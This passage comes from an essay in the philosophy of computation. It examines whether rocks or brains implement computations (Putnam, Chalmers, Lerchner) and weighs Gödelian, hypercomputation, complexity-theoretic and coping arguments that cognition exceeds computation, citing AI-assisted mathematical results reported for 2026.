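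The rock also fails to match the rest of the machine table. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which lead to each other and which this run never visits. Nothing about the rock corresponds to the rule that C leads to D. The rock has matched only one run of the machine, which Chalmers calls a trace, much as a film of a chess game shows every move in order but can't respond to a different move.

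Chalmers then repairs the proof. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is a part that goes through a series of different states whatever the weather. It also contains a dial, which is a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it (a mark on the surface will do). With the dial at 1, we label the clock's states Even, Odd, Even and so on. With the dial at 2, we label them C, D, C and so on. Every rule in the table then has a counterpart in the rock that would also hold on cloudy days. So anything that contains a clock and a dial does implement every automaton without inputs.

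Chalmers thinks the part of Putnam's theorem that survives is harmless because it covers only automata without inputs. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat itself. A theory of cognition has to account for the fact that a person might have acted differently if the world had been slightly different.

### Putting the inputs back

We give the rock the string 1, 0, 1, 1, using a hammer tap for 1 and a minute without a tap for 0. The automaton starts in Even and goes through Odd, Odd, Even and Odd, so we label the rock's states s1 to s5 in that order, and the labels fit the run. But if the second digit had been a 1, the automaton would have gone back to Even, while the rock's clock would still have moved on to its third state, which is labelled Odd. Relabelling doesn't help, because the third state would have to be Odd for one string and Even for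 the other. Putnam's construction fails here because the rock's states depend on the time and not on the taps.

It can be rescued if the taps leave marks. A rock that gets a chip for every tap (1) and a scratch for every quiet minute (0) carries a complete record of its inputs on its surface. We can label every record with an odd number of chips Odd, and every other record Even. After 1, 0, the rock is in an Odd state. Another 1 would put it in an Even state and another 0 would leave it in an Odd one, as the table requires. The rock's states would also match the table for strings that nobody ever taps out. On the definition so far, the chipped rock implements the even/odd automaton.

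Chalmers proves that any system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every finite automaton that gives the same outputs as the system for the same inputs. He imagines one machine that outputs 0 for every input, and another that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine had a dial and a complete record of its inputs, it would implement the prime tester. He finds this counterintuitive but thinks "we are stuck with it".

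Putnam had already seen that if getting the outputs right is enough to implement the automaton, functionalism about the mind turns into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Chalmers agrees that this is very nearly true, as long as the theory uses automata of this simple kind. Under such a theory, two people who each carried a dial and a video camera would be mentally alike if they behaved alike.

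### Splitting the state into parts

Chalmers thinks the trouble arises because the even/odd automaton's states have no parts, whereas brains and computers have many parts that affect one another. He therefore turns to combinatorial-state automata, whose states have many parts, and bases his argument for computational sufficiency on them. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each part. The system must also follow the automaton's rules for every combination of the parts' states, including combinations that could arise only if someone set the regions one by one.

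A machine that counts 1s in fours is a small example. It stores the count as two binary digits, which go through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then return to 00. Each 1 flips the right digit, and flips the left digit only if the right digit was 1 beforehand.

We can let the left half of the chipped rock stand for the left digit and the right half for the right digit, with a full record of the taps on each. To test the rules, we combine a left half that has been tapped twice with a right half that has been tapped once. Two in binary is 10, so the left digit is 1. One is 01, so the right digit is also 1. Together they represent 11, and one more tap should produce 00. But that tap gives the left half a third chip, and three is 11, so the left digit stays at 1. The rule for the left digit depends on the right digit, but nothing in the left half registers the state of the right half.

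The trick would still work if each part absorbed the complete records of all the others at every step. With three parts, the records would triple at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the rock would soon be larger than the known universe. An automaton complex enough for a mind would have far more than three parts, so no real rock implements one in this way.

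Chalmers admits that his account is imperfect. The gigantic sham remains logically possible, and he would like a further condition to exclude it, perhaps requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each rule. The account may also be too strict about ordinary computers. With virtual memory, the computer moves an item of data between physical locations, so the item has no region of its own.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies by defending a weaker result than Putnam's. Even if the rock doesn't implement the whole automaton, it still goes through the sequence of states for one run on one input. That would matter if conscious experience depended only on what actually happens in a system. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a related difficulty in 1989. Blocking an idle connection changes what a system would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that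 this changes what the system feels.

This is a serious problem for computational theories of consciousness. I don't think it carries over to intelligence, because intelligence is competence across varied and new situations, including what a system would do in situations that never arise. Copying out a page of correct answers doesn't make a pupil good at arithmetic, since he would have written the same page whatever the questions were.

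### When the labels do all the work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used complexity theory, the study of how much work it takes to solve problems, to object to such mappings. Suppose someone says a waterfall plays chess. To get a move out of it, we need a program that translates the board position into facts about the water and the water's motion back into a move. If that program could find the move just as easily without the waterfall, the waterfall contributes nothing. In the case of the sunlit rock, we knew which minutes to call Even only because we had run the automaton ourselves.

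A forum essay, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, uses the whole numbers to show that these mappings are empty. If we pair step 1 of a program with the number 1, step 2 with the number 2, and so on, the numbers "implement" any Turing machine, but the pairing only lists the steps.

Aaronson's test also rules out the chipped rock, which Chalmers's first definition had allowed. We can learn the parity from the lamp by seeing whether it is on. The rock only stores a record, so we have to go through the chips and work out the parity ourselves, which is the automaton's whole job. The test doesn't exclude water on principle. In experiments with a real bucket of water, a simple reading of the ripples solved problems that the same reading of the inputs could not. The test can also apply to brains, even though nobody reads a brain to find out what it has computed, because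 muscles and glands can take the reader's place. The parity of the chips could govern an animal's movements only if some further mechanism extracted it.

Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed another restriction in 2024, which they call the robust mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, of which Piccinini is a co-author, lists three conditions:

- For every value of every variable in the computation, the system must have corresponding physical states in some subsystem.
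- The changes between physical states must match the changes between computational states.
- Each physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for.

The sunlit rock fails the last condition. If we know it is in s3, we know this is the second Even of the run, which we couldn't learn from the label Even alone. The chipped rock fails for the same reason, since we can read the entire history from its chips.

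This neatly excludes both, but it is hard to apply strictly. A pull switch wears a little with every pull, so a close inspection would show roughly how often someone had used it, and the lamp would be excluded too. To avoid this, we have to consider the switch's position and ignore its wear. That is sensible, and perhaps the reference to subsystems is there to allow it, but what the criterion excludes then depends a good deal on what we choose to ignore.

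Other restricted accounts require that one physical state cause the next, or that the system have a disposition to move from one to the other. All of them exclude the sunlit rock, because the sun causes its changes. But they still allow that everything performs some computation. Chalmers notes that every system implements a trivial one-state automaton, and that most implement a two-state one.

### One gate, two functions

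Even in a real computing device, physical behavior may not determine which computation the device performs. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, give the example of an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because the output is true when at least one input is.

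The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker call their general version the multiple-computations theorem. Because there are many ways to group a system's microscopic states, a system that implements one computation implements others at the same time. Hemmo and Shenker deny that the system's interaction with its surroundings singles out one of these computations.

Chalmers doesn't see such cases as a problem, since a computer can run several programs at once and a brain presumably implements many automata, depending on the part and level of detail we consider. That the brain implements each of them is a fact about it, whichever one interests us. The claim that something computes would be vacuous only if every system implemented every computation. Bishop and Nasuto themselves concede that the number of consistent readings falls as a system becomes more complex, but they insist that more than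 one always remains.

How much this matters for intelligence depends on the case. Suppose the gate is inside an animal, with one input at 5 volts when the animal smells a fox, the other at 5 volts when it hears one, and a 5-volt output making it run. On the AND reading, the animal runs when it both smells and hears the fox, and on the OR reading, it stays put when either sign is missing. Both describe the same behavior, so the animal's competence doesn't depend on which reading we choose.

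Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, has a harder example. His gate has three levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middling otherwise. If middling is grouped with low, the gate computes AND, and if it is grouped with high, the gate computes OR. This time the two readings disagree about an animal that has only smelled the fox. But the animal's legs either respond to a middling output or they don't. Hemmo and Shenker could answer that one can also group the states of the legs in several ways. That is true, but whether the animal runs also affects whether the fox eats it.

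Appealing to what the gate is for leads to a mechanistic account of computation, on which a system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of transforming its states according to a rule. Coelho Mollo's *Against computational perspectivalism* defends such an account against the view that what a system computes depends on our perspective. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski derives the functions from natural selection, so they don't require an engineer or interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms that work but doesn't give them a computational description. They are right that evolution leaves some choice of description open, but it leaves far less open than Putnam's rock did, and the case of the fox narrows the choice further.

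On the semantic account, by contrast, computing is the processing of representations. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". On this account, rocks don't compute as long as nothing in them represents anything, and what the gate computes depends on what its voltages represent. But explaining minds by computation then requires an account of representation that doesn't presuppose a mind.

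### Müller's dilemma

Dodig-Crnkovic and Wolfram don't need Putnam's labels, because they think nature itself computes. Müller (2014) argues in *Pancomputationalism* that a theory that everything is a computer risks having no content unless its proponents say what something would have to be like not to be one.

Müller takes the example of a bouncing ball. Someone who says "this is all computation" may mean that bouncing is nothing but computing. If so, the computational facts fix the physical facts, and two processes that perform the same computation must be the same physical process. A computer that reproduced a hurricane's computation would then produce a hurricane. But the same computation can run on very different hardware. Müller quotes Deutsch, who is sympathetic to the idea of a computing universe, as saying that for this reason the theory of computation cannot explain hardware.

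A defender of digital physics can answer the hurricane objection. If the universe is a cellular automaton, then a storm is one pattern of cells and a laptop running a weather model is another, so at the lowest level they perform different computations. I think this answer works, but it makes only the lowest-level computation responsible for what things are, and the computations that neuroscientists attribute to brains are far above that level. So even if the universe computes, that would not support the claim that the mind is computation.

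The person watching the ball may mean only that we can completely describe its motion in computational terms. Müller answers that any process normally has several formal descriptions and that nothing in the process makes one of them correct. A description needs a purpose, and since a bouncing ball has none of its own, the observer supplies it. This version is therefore too weak to be a theory of the universe, which leaves only the metaphor.

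The dilemma is less damaging to a theory that is only about minds. Chalmers believes, roughly, that the same computation produces the same thought, which isn't absurd in the way the equivalent claim about hurricanes is, but needs a separate argument either way. Müller also makes an exception for intentional processes and perhaps for evolved ones, which may have functions of their own. Bacteria and brains fall within that exception.

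### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, revives Searle's broader conclusion in a form that allows no such exception. He argues that running a program can never produce conscious experience, but his main premise is about computation in general and would also affect theories of intelligence.

Lerchner grants that a transistor settles into stable voltages on its own, which he calls discretization. Treating a whole range of voltages as one symbol, such as "1", is a further step, which he calls alphabetization. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it doesn't count as a change in the computation, and he thinks this is only because somebody has decided to disregard it. Likewise, a series of voltages could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and the voltages alone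 don't determine which.

Lerchner says that a "mapmaker" makes the decision. This is a living agent that has experiences, forms concepts from them and assigns physical tokens to the concepts. Computation therefore depends on concepts, and concepts on experience, so on his account computation can't explain experience. He allows that an artificial system could also have experience, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program.

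A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, argues that the mapmaker must itself be part of the brain. If so, Lerchner still has to show that what the mapmaker does isn't computation. The reply also quotes another critic, Alex Bogdan, who says that Lerchner makes having concepts depend on conscious experience and so risks settling the issue by definition. This criticism seems fair, because Lerchner says that a category found by a learning algorithm isn't a concept unless experience anchors it, and someone who thinks concepts are abilities to sort and infer has no reason to agree.

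In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) try to remove the need for someone to map computations onto a physical system. They count a computational structure as real if one can specify it without outside interpretation and if it shows up in how the system responds to interventions. Bishop and Nasuto report that Kanai contrasts a map, which needs a mapmaker, with a mechanism, which does not.

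Bishop and Nasuto, who side with Lerchner, object that "the right organisation" is still an abstract type, which many systems could share, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. The same objection would apply to acids, a type that chemists had to define, yet lemon juice dissolved chalk before there were any chemists. It would also apply to their own proposal that consciousness requires a metabolism in which the whole organism produces and maintains each of its parts, since that is a type shared by bacteria and elephants.

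They have a better point when they say that two systems might have the same causal organisation even though only one has a stake in its own survival. But that is a claim about what a mind needs besides computation, and it doesn't show that whether something computes depends on the observer. The philosopher Ron Chrisley argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness and still be an indispensable part of some combination that is enough, just as a McLaren can't win a Grand Prix without a driver but may be part of what wins it. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical processes alone produce the result and that "computation" is only a label for some of them, but one could say the same of "engine".

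In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan answers the general charge that attributing computation to a physical system confuses a map with its territory. Every model attributes some properties to its target and not others. Colours on a map, for example, may stand for hills or political borders, or may only make the map easier to read. We have to be careful about which features of a computational model we take literally, but the model is true of a system if the system has the properties the model attributes to it.

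Lerchner's own transistor example shows how a system can have such properties without an interpreter. If the next transistor responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, the difference has no effect on what the circuit does next, whether or not anyone has decided to ignore it. The swimming bacterium's chemistry likewise groups together food molecules that bind to different receptors. Lerchner comes close to accepting this when he says that an organism doesn't choose its categories and that its metabolism filters the environment into discrete states. If chemistry can do that without an interpreter, it isn't clear why a circuit can't. He is right that only we can make a series of voltages represent share prices, but that is a point about meaning, and the even/odd table is true of the lamp whatever the lamp means to anyone.

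### Two claims, different damage

The full version of Putnam's theorem would have proved the unlimited form of pancomputationalism about everything. It would also have ruined pancomputationalism about intelligence, because a rock would have computed whatever a brain computes. But the theorem fails once the computation must have inputs and separate parts. That leaves the limited claim that everything computes something, if only as an automaton with one state. This claim is probably true, but we learn almost nothing about rocks from it. Müller's dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants to draw a stronger conclusion from it.

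If everything computes something, every intelligent system computes, and no discovery about an organism or a machine could show otherwise. Agüera y Arcas's claim that intelligence requires computation is therefore worth testing only if he names a computation that some things don't perform, as he does when he says that bacteria predict and storms don't.

The chipped rock is a bigger problem for theories based only on inputs and outputs, or on states without parts. Such theories can't distinguish the machine that tests for primes from the one that always outputs 0. A theory like Chalmers's can, but applying it to a brain or a language model requires knowing how the parts inside affect one another.

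Lerchner's argument would be the most damaging of all if it worked. It would imply that computation could not have made bacteria good at finding food, unless they are mapmakers themselves, because they found it for billions of years before anyone else existed to sort their states into symbols. The argument would still not show that computers lack intelligence in the sense of competence, and he doesn't try to show that. He thinks artificial general intelligence may well arrive, as a highly capable tool that feels nothing.

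## Mathematical arguments that cognition exceeds computation

Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If people could reliably do something that no Turing machine can, then computation in Turing's sense wouldn't fully account for human intelligence. The best-known attempt to find such an ability starts from a theorem about arithmetic.

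### Gödel's theorem

A formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, is a set of axioms with rules of inference so exact that a machine can check any proof just by comparing symbols. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about every formal system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation) and contains a certain amount of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, such a system can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

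Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. A claim about proofs, such as "F contains a proof of formula 512", thereby became a claim about numbers, which F can express. He then constructed an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true if and only if F contains no proof of G. Suppose F did prove G. Checking a proof is a mechanical matter that F can handle, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. But that amounts to proving that G is false, and F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, and so G is true. (Showing that F can't disprove G either takes a little more work.)

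This reasoning is simple enough to formalize in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove "F is consistent", it could prove G, which we have just ruled out. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, inferred that minds are not machines. His argument comes to this:

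1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system F, because it has a limited number of starting assumptions and kinds of operation, and we can write them all down.
2. If F is consistent, then its sentence G is true and the machine can't produce it.
3. A human being can see that G is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel sentence. A machine that keeps adding such sentences automatically has one too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and Lucas then points to something it can't do. He grants that machines may outdo people at almost everything else, but one gap is enough for him, however trivial, because he wants to show that minds and machines differ, not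 that minds are better.

The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's proof gives us only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G", which the machine can prove as well as we can. To assert G itself, we have to know that F is consistent. Few mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but here F is whatever system matches the mathematician's own mind. If the mind really is F, then by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove F's consistency. The logician Krajewski (2020) rejects Lucas's conclusion but accepts that, by Gödel's result, we can't prove that we are consistent.

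Lucas anticipated the objection that human minds are inconsistent. He grants that people contradict themselves, but writes that their contradictions are like a machine's malfunctions rather than its program, because people withdraw one of the two claims when they notice the conflict. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a thoroughly inconsistent mind would assert anything, which human minds don't do. He also thinks we must assume our own consistency in order to think.

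The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that even if we assume we are consistent, that doesn't make us so. Our reasoning might also contain a contradiction that is too hard to find for anyone to have noticed it. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed to be common sense until logicians derived a contradiction from it. He answers that mathematicians would repair arithmetic if the same thing happened there. No doubt they would, but if they may have to repair it later, they don't yet know that it is consistent. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) recounts Turing's earlier suggestion that the obvious way around Gödel's theorem is to stop expecting an intelligent machine to be consistent.

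In 1962, C. H. Whiteley replied by applying the argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so he can't consistently assert it, and the sentence is therefore true. Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody concludes from this that other people's minds exceed Lucas's in kind.

### Not knowing which machine you are

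In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone being inconsistent. Constructing a machine's Gödel sentence requires understanding its program, and a program equal to a human mind might be far too complicated for a human to understand. Lucas later answered that he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows that the trouble goes deeper than complexity. He considers an idealized mind that never tires or dies, and writes K for everything that it could prove. T is the set of true statements, and F is now the set of statements that a given system proves. What Gödel's theorem supports is this:

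If K contains a proof that F ⊆ T, then F ⊊ K.

If a mind can prove that a system never errs, it can also prove something that the system can't. Lucas needs that conclusion without the condition. Koellner asks whether Lucas could derive it from a formal theory of F, K and T that makes many assumptions in his favor, including that the mind knows every truth of elementary logic. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had already established which views about minds and machines contradict that theory.

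| View | Does it contradict the theory? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the idealized mind can prove. | No |
| The mind can know that some Turing machine matches it. | No |
| The mind can know, of one particular Turing machine, that it matches that machine. | Yes |

The last two rows sound alike but differ. A person can know that one ticket in a box will win without knowing which one. Similarly, a mind could know that it is a Turing machine without being able to tell which one. Lucas's argument therefore succeeds only if the mechanist can name the right machine and prove that it is the right one, and a computationalist doesn't have to be able to do either.

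Gödel was more careful than the people who used his theorem. He claimed only that either no machine matches the human mind or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof will ever settle. Koellner shows that this claim follows in the same formal theory. Gödel believed the first alternative but didn't think he had proved it.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. Bishop's *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) traces the argument from Lucas to Penrose and gives Penrose's main conclusion, roughly that mathematicians don't discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Koellner proves a version of this, but it amounts to Gödel's conditional again. Mathematicians could still be using an algorithm that is sound but that nobody can know to be sound, or one that sometimes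 makes mistakes. Penrose's second book has a subtler argument, which requires a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth. Logicians still disagree about whether such a notion can be made precise without paradox.

### Penrose's prediction and the proofs of 2026

Penrose's view also led to a testable expectation. If mathematical understanding isn't algorithmic, computers should be good at calculating and bad at problems that call for insight. One example in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* is a chess position in which the weaker side can easily draw by staying behind an unbroken wall of pawns. Deep Thought, one of the strongest chess computers of its day, instead opened its own wall to capture a rook.

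In 2018 Koellner illustrated how hard it can be to "see" that a system is consistent by adding the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to Peano arithmetic. The enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and nobody then knew whether it was. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

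This was joint work by Alpöge and Claude. In Alpöge's account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news's *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is hard to say how much of the insight came from each. Results that needed less human guidance offer a cleaner test. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast drawn by Konstantin Kakaes in *Quanta Magazine*. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, with people supplying little beyond the question.

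Blind search doesn't explain such results. If a proof has a hundred steps and each step has only ten options, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that finds the right one needs some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight. Penrose's prediction has failed if it is read as a claim about what computers could discover.

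In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that these aren't proofs in the full sense, because a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. Their complaint is reasonable, since written versions of the Riemann argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. But Penrose's prediction was about what a machine could contribute to a proof, whether or not readers could learn from it. If a mathematician left a correct proof that no colleague could follow, we would wish she had explained it better, but we wouldn't doubt that she had had ideas. One can still hold, as Penrose does, that real understanding is conscious, but that view no longer predicts which theorems a computer will fail to prove.

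None of this refutes Lucas's formal argument, because he allowed that a machine might do any particular piece of mathematics except establish its own Gödel sentence. But the checking of the Riemann proof does bear on his third premise. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including the small core of Lean that every proof has to pass. He responded by writing a checker, along with a proof that the checker can't accept a false proof. That guarantee holds only "relative to set theory", in the words of the Lean and Mathlib communities. Set theory can't prove its own consistency, so at this point the software and the people both rely on the fact that nobody has found a contradiction in set theory in a century of use.

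Some people locate the human contribution in choosing which assumptions to trust. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) distinguishes choosing assumptions from deriving their consequences. Lucas and Penrose picture a machine that can only derive consequences. But mathematicians choose assumptions informally and sometimes badly, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same.

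### Exact real numbers

A Turing machine works with separate symbols, while the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies smoothly. Some people have hoped to find in this difference a form of hypercomputation, which is the computing of things that no Turing machine can compute. The argument needs quite strong premises:

1. Some physical quantities in the brain can have any real number as their exact value.
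2. What the brain does depends on those values to unlimited precision.
3. A system that uses exact real numbers can do things that no Turing machine can.
4. So a brain can do things that no Turing machine can.

Smooth variation alone doesn't show that a system exceeds computation. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, mentions the engineer Vannevar Bush's Differential Analyser of 1931, which represented numbers by continuous physical quantities. Engineers used such analog computers mainly to solve differential equations, and a digital computer can normally approximate the same solutions to as many decimal places as anyone wants.

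The third premise is true, however. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a neural network with a fixed number of units can compute functions that no Turing machine can, provided that its connection strengths may be any real numbers. If the strengths are all fractions, the network can compute only what a Turing machine can. The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits that a single real number can hold.

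One connection strength in the network could be a binary number whose nth digit after the point is 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs eventually stops, and 0 if it doesn't. If the number begins 0.1011, doubling it gives 1.011, so the first digit is 1. The network then removes the 1 and doubles what is left, which gives 0.11, so the second digit is 0. Repeating this until it has doubled n times gives the answer for the nth program, so the network solves the halting problem.

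The argument fails at its second premise. Each doubling also doubles any error. If the voltage that stores the number fluctuates by one part in a thousand, then after ten doublings the error is 1,024 times as large and exceeds the signal. Reading a thousand digits would require a voltage accurate to about one part in 10³⁰¹. Neurons are far less precise, because heat jostles their molecules and their ion channels open and close partly at random. Without noise, such networks could compute more than a Turing machine, but Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that under common kinds of noise they can do no more than finite-state automata, the weaker class of machines that includes the device that tracks odd and even.

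The logician Martin Davis objected that such proposals, which store the answers in a connection strength, get uncomputable results out only by putting uncomputable numbers in. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a partial exception, a wave whose starting shape a Turing machine can compute but whose later shape it can't. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong later showed that this result depends on how one measures the closeness of two waves, and that the later shape is computable under measures better suited to physics.

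If a brain did use exact real numbers, that would refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, and Agüera y Arcas could no longer rely on the equivalence of all universal computers in his argument. It wouldn't refute the view that intelligence is computation in the broad sense, because the doubling network follows a rule that we can state without mentioning what the network is made of.

### Learning that would take too long

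A Turing machine may be able to solve a problem in principle but need longer than the age of the universe to do it. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems, and NP is the class for which checking a proposed solution is tractable. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would make every problem in NP tractable. If P and NP differ, no NP-hard problem is tractable. Nearly all specialists think they do differ, but nobody has proved it.

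Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, used this theory to argue that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by training on data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, sets out their reasoning and disputes it. In outline it runs as follows:

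1. To make human-like AI by machine learning is to solve a problem they call AI-by-Learning.
2. Anyone with an efficient method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, efficiently.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.
4. So AI-by-Learning is intractable too.

In AI-by-Learning, the learner receives examples of situations paired with what people did in them. It must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds acceptably more often than random guessing would. If 20 of 1,000 possible responses are acceptable, guessing succeeds 2% of the time. The program must beat this rate by a margin that may shrink as the situation's size, n, grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Van Rooij and colleagues chose this generous standard so that failure to meet it would be more significant.

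In the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, one receives n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program always predicts the label or every short program does barely better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Someone with a general learning method could run it on the examples and check whether it found a program that beat chance.

Guerzhoy objects to the second premise. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance may follow any pattern, including patterns built to defeat learners, whereas the examples in AI-by-Learning come from people, whose behaviour is highly structured. Their chess moves obey the rules, for instance. A method might learn very well from human behaviour but fail on patterns built to defeat learners. It wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the hardness of that problem doesn't rule it out. If AI-by-Learning instead covers every possible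 pattern, the theorem holds but only restates the well-known result that some functions are too hard to learn.

He also tests the proof by replacing "human-like behaviour" throughout with "recognizing the objects in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012.

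One might repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that really is close to arbitrary, since people can carry out algorithms and some algorithms are very hard to infer from their results. Guerzhoy answers that human working memory is small, so people mostly do this on paper, and the intermediate steps on the paper would help the learner. Leaving the steps out makes the problem hard but uninteresting. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but this has no bearing on whether a machine can learn to hold a conversation. Guerzhoy has shown that this theorem doesn't rule out human-like AI, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is achievable.

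Even a sound version of the theorem wouldn't count against computationalism. Van Rooij and colleagues regard the idea that cognition is computation as a useful tool for cognitive science, and the difficulty they describe is in finding a program that behaves like a person. *Intractability in cognitive science* (2025) describes a related paper in which Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij prove that inferring the processes behind behaviour is intractable in general, even from complete and error-free observations. If so, psychologists may never identify a mind's program from behaviour alone, even if the mind has one.

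Results of this sort depend on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by finding a faster method for 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about whether a logical formula can be true. The hypothesis was that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Its refutation does not affect the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, because the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 proof that a certain kind of program learning is NP-hard. The argument assumes that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm, even one that makes random choices. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and remains open.

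The further claim that the time needed must grow exponentially did lose support. With 10,000 variables, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need a number of steps about 3,000 digits long. A method that takes 2 to the power √n steps would need about 10³⁰, which is vastly fewer but still far too many. The arguments from Gödel and from exact real numbers don't depend on either assumption, since they are about what machines can compute given unlimited time.

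### Coping with systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith think that the gap between minds and computers shows up in everyday life. Their 2022 book starts from systems that nobody can model well enough to predict, often because tiny differences at the start become large differences later. The doubling that ruined the analog network does the same to a weather forecast. Simon reconstructs what he calls their coping argument:

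1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model, meaning one whose predictions are accurate enough to rely on where we need them.
2. We cope with the world.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if we have adequate computational models of some of those systems, namely the ones around us.
4. So our brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that people manage because they are dynamically coupled to their surroundings, so that each continuously affects the other. They deny that this coupling is computation of any kind, analog or digital.

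Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument and says that the others rely on two meanings of "cope". If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models would, then people don't cope, because they misjudge storms, epidemics and one another all the time. If it means getting by, then the second premise is true but the third is false, because computation can be useful without a complete model.

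A ship's autopilot is a good example. It can't predict the waves, but it repeatedly measures how far the ship has strayed from its heading, works out a correction and turns the rudder. It is coupled to the sea in just the way Landgrebe and Smith describe, and it does this by computing. They could fairly reply that an autopilot handles one task that an engineer has defined for it, while people cope with situations nobody has defined in advance. But that is a different argument, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict the waves.

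Their second argument is that brains are too complex to model adequately, so we can't emulate them in a computer, and therefore they aren't computers. Simon again finds two meanings, this time in the idea of emulating a brain. It could mean reproducing a particular brain, including its future behavior, or producing a working brain of the human kind. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically. Anyone can build a second one, though its motion will soon diverge from the first's. Similarly, producing a working human brain doesn't require matching a particular brain's future behavior, and failing to match it wouldn't show that brains don't compute.

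### Picking out what is relevant

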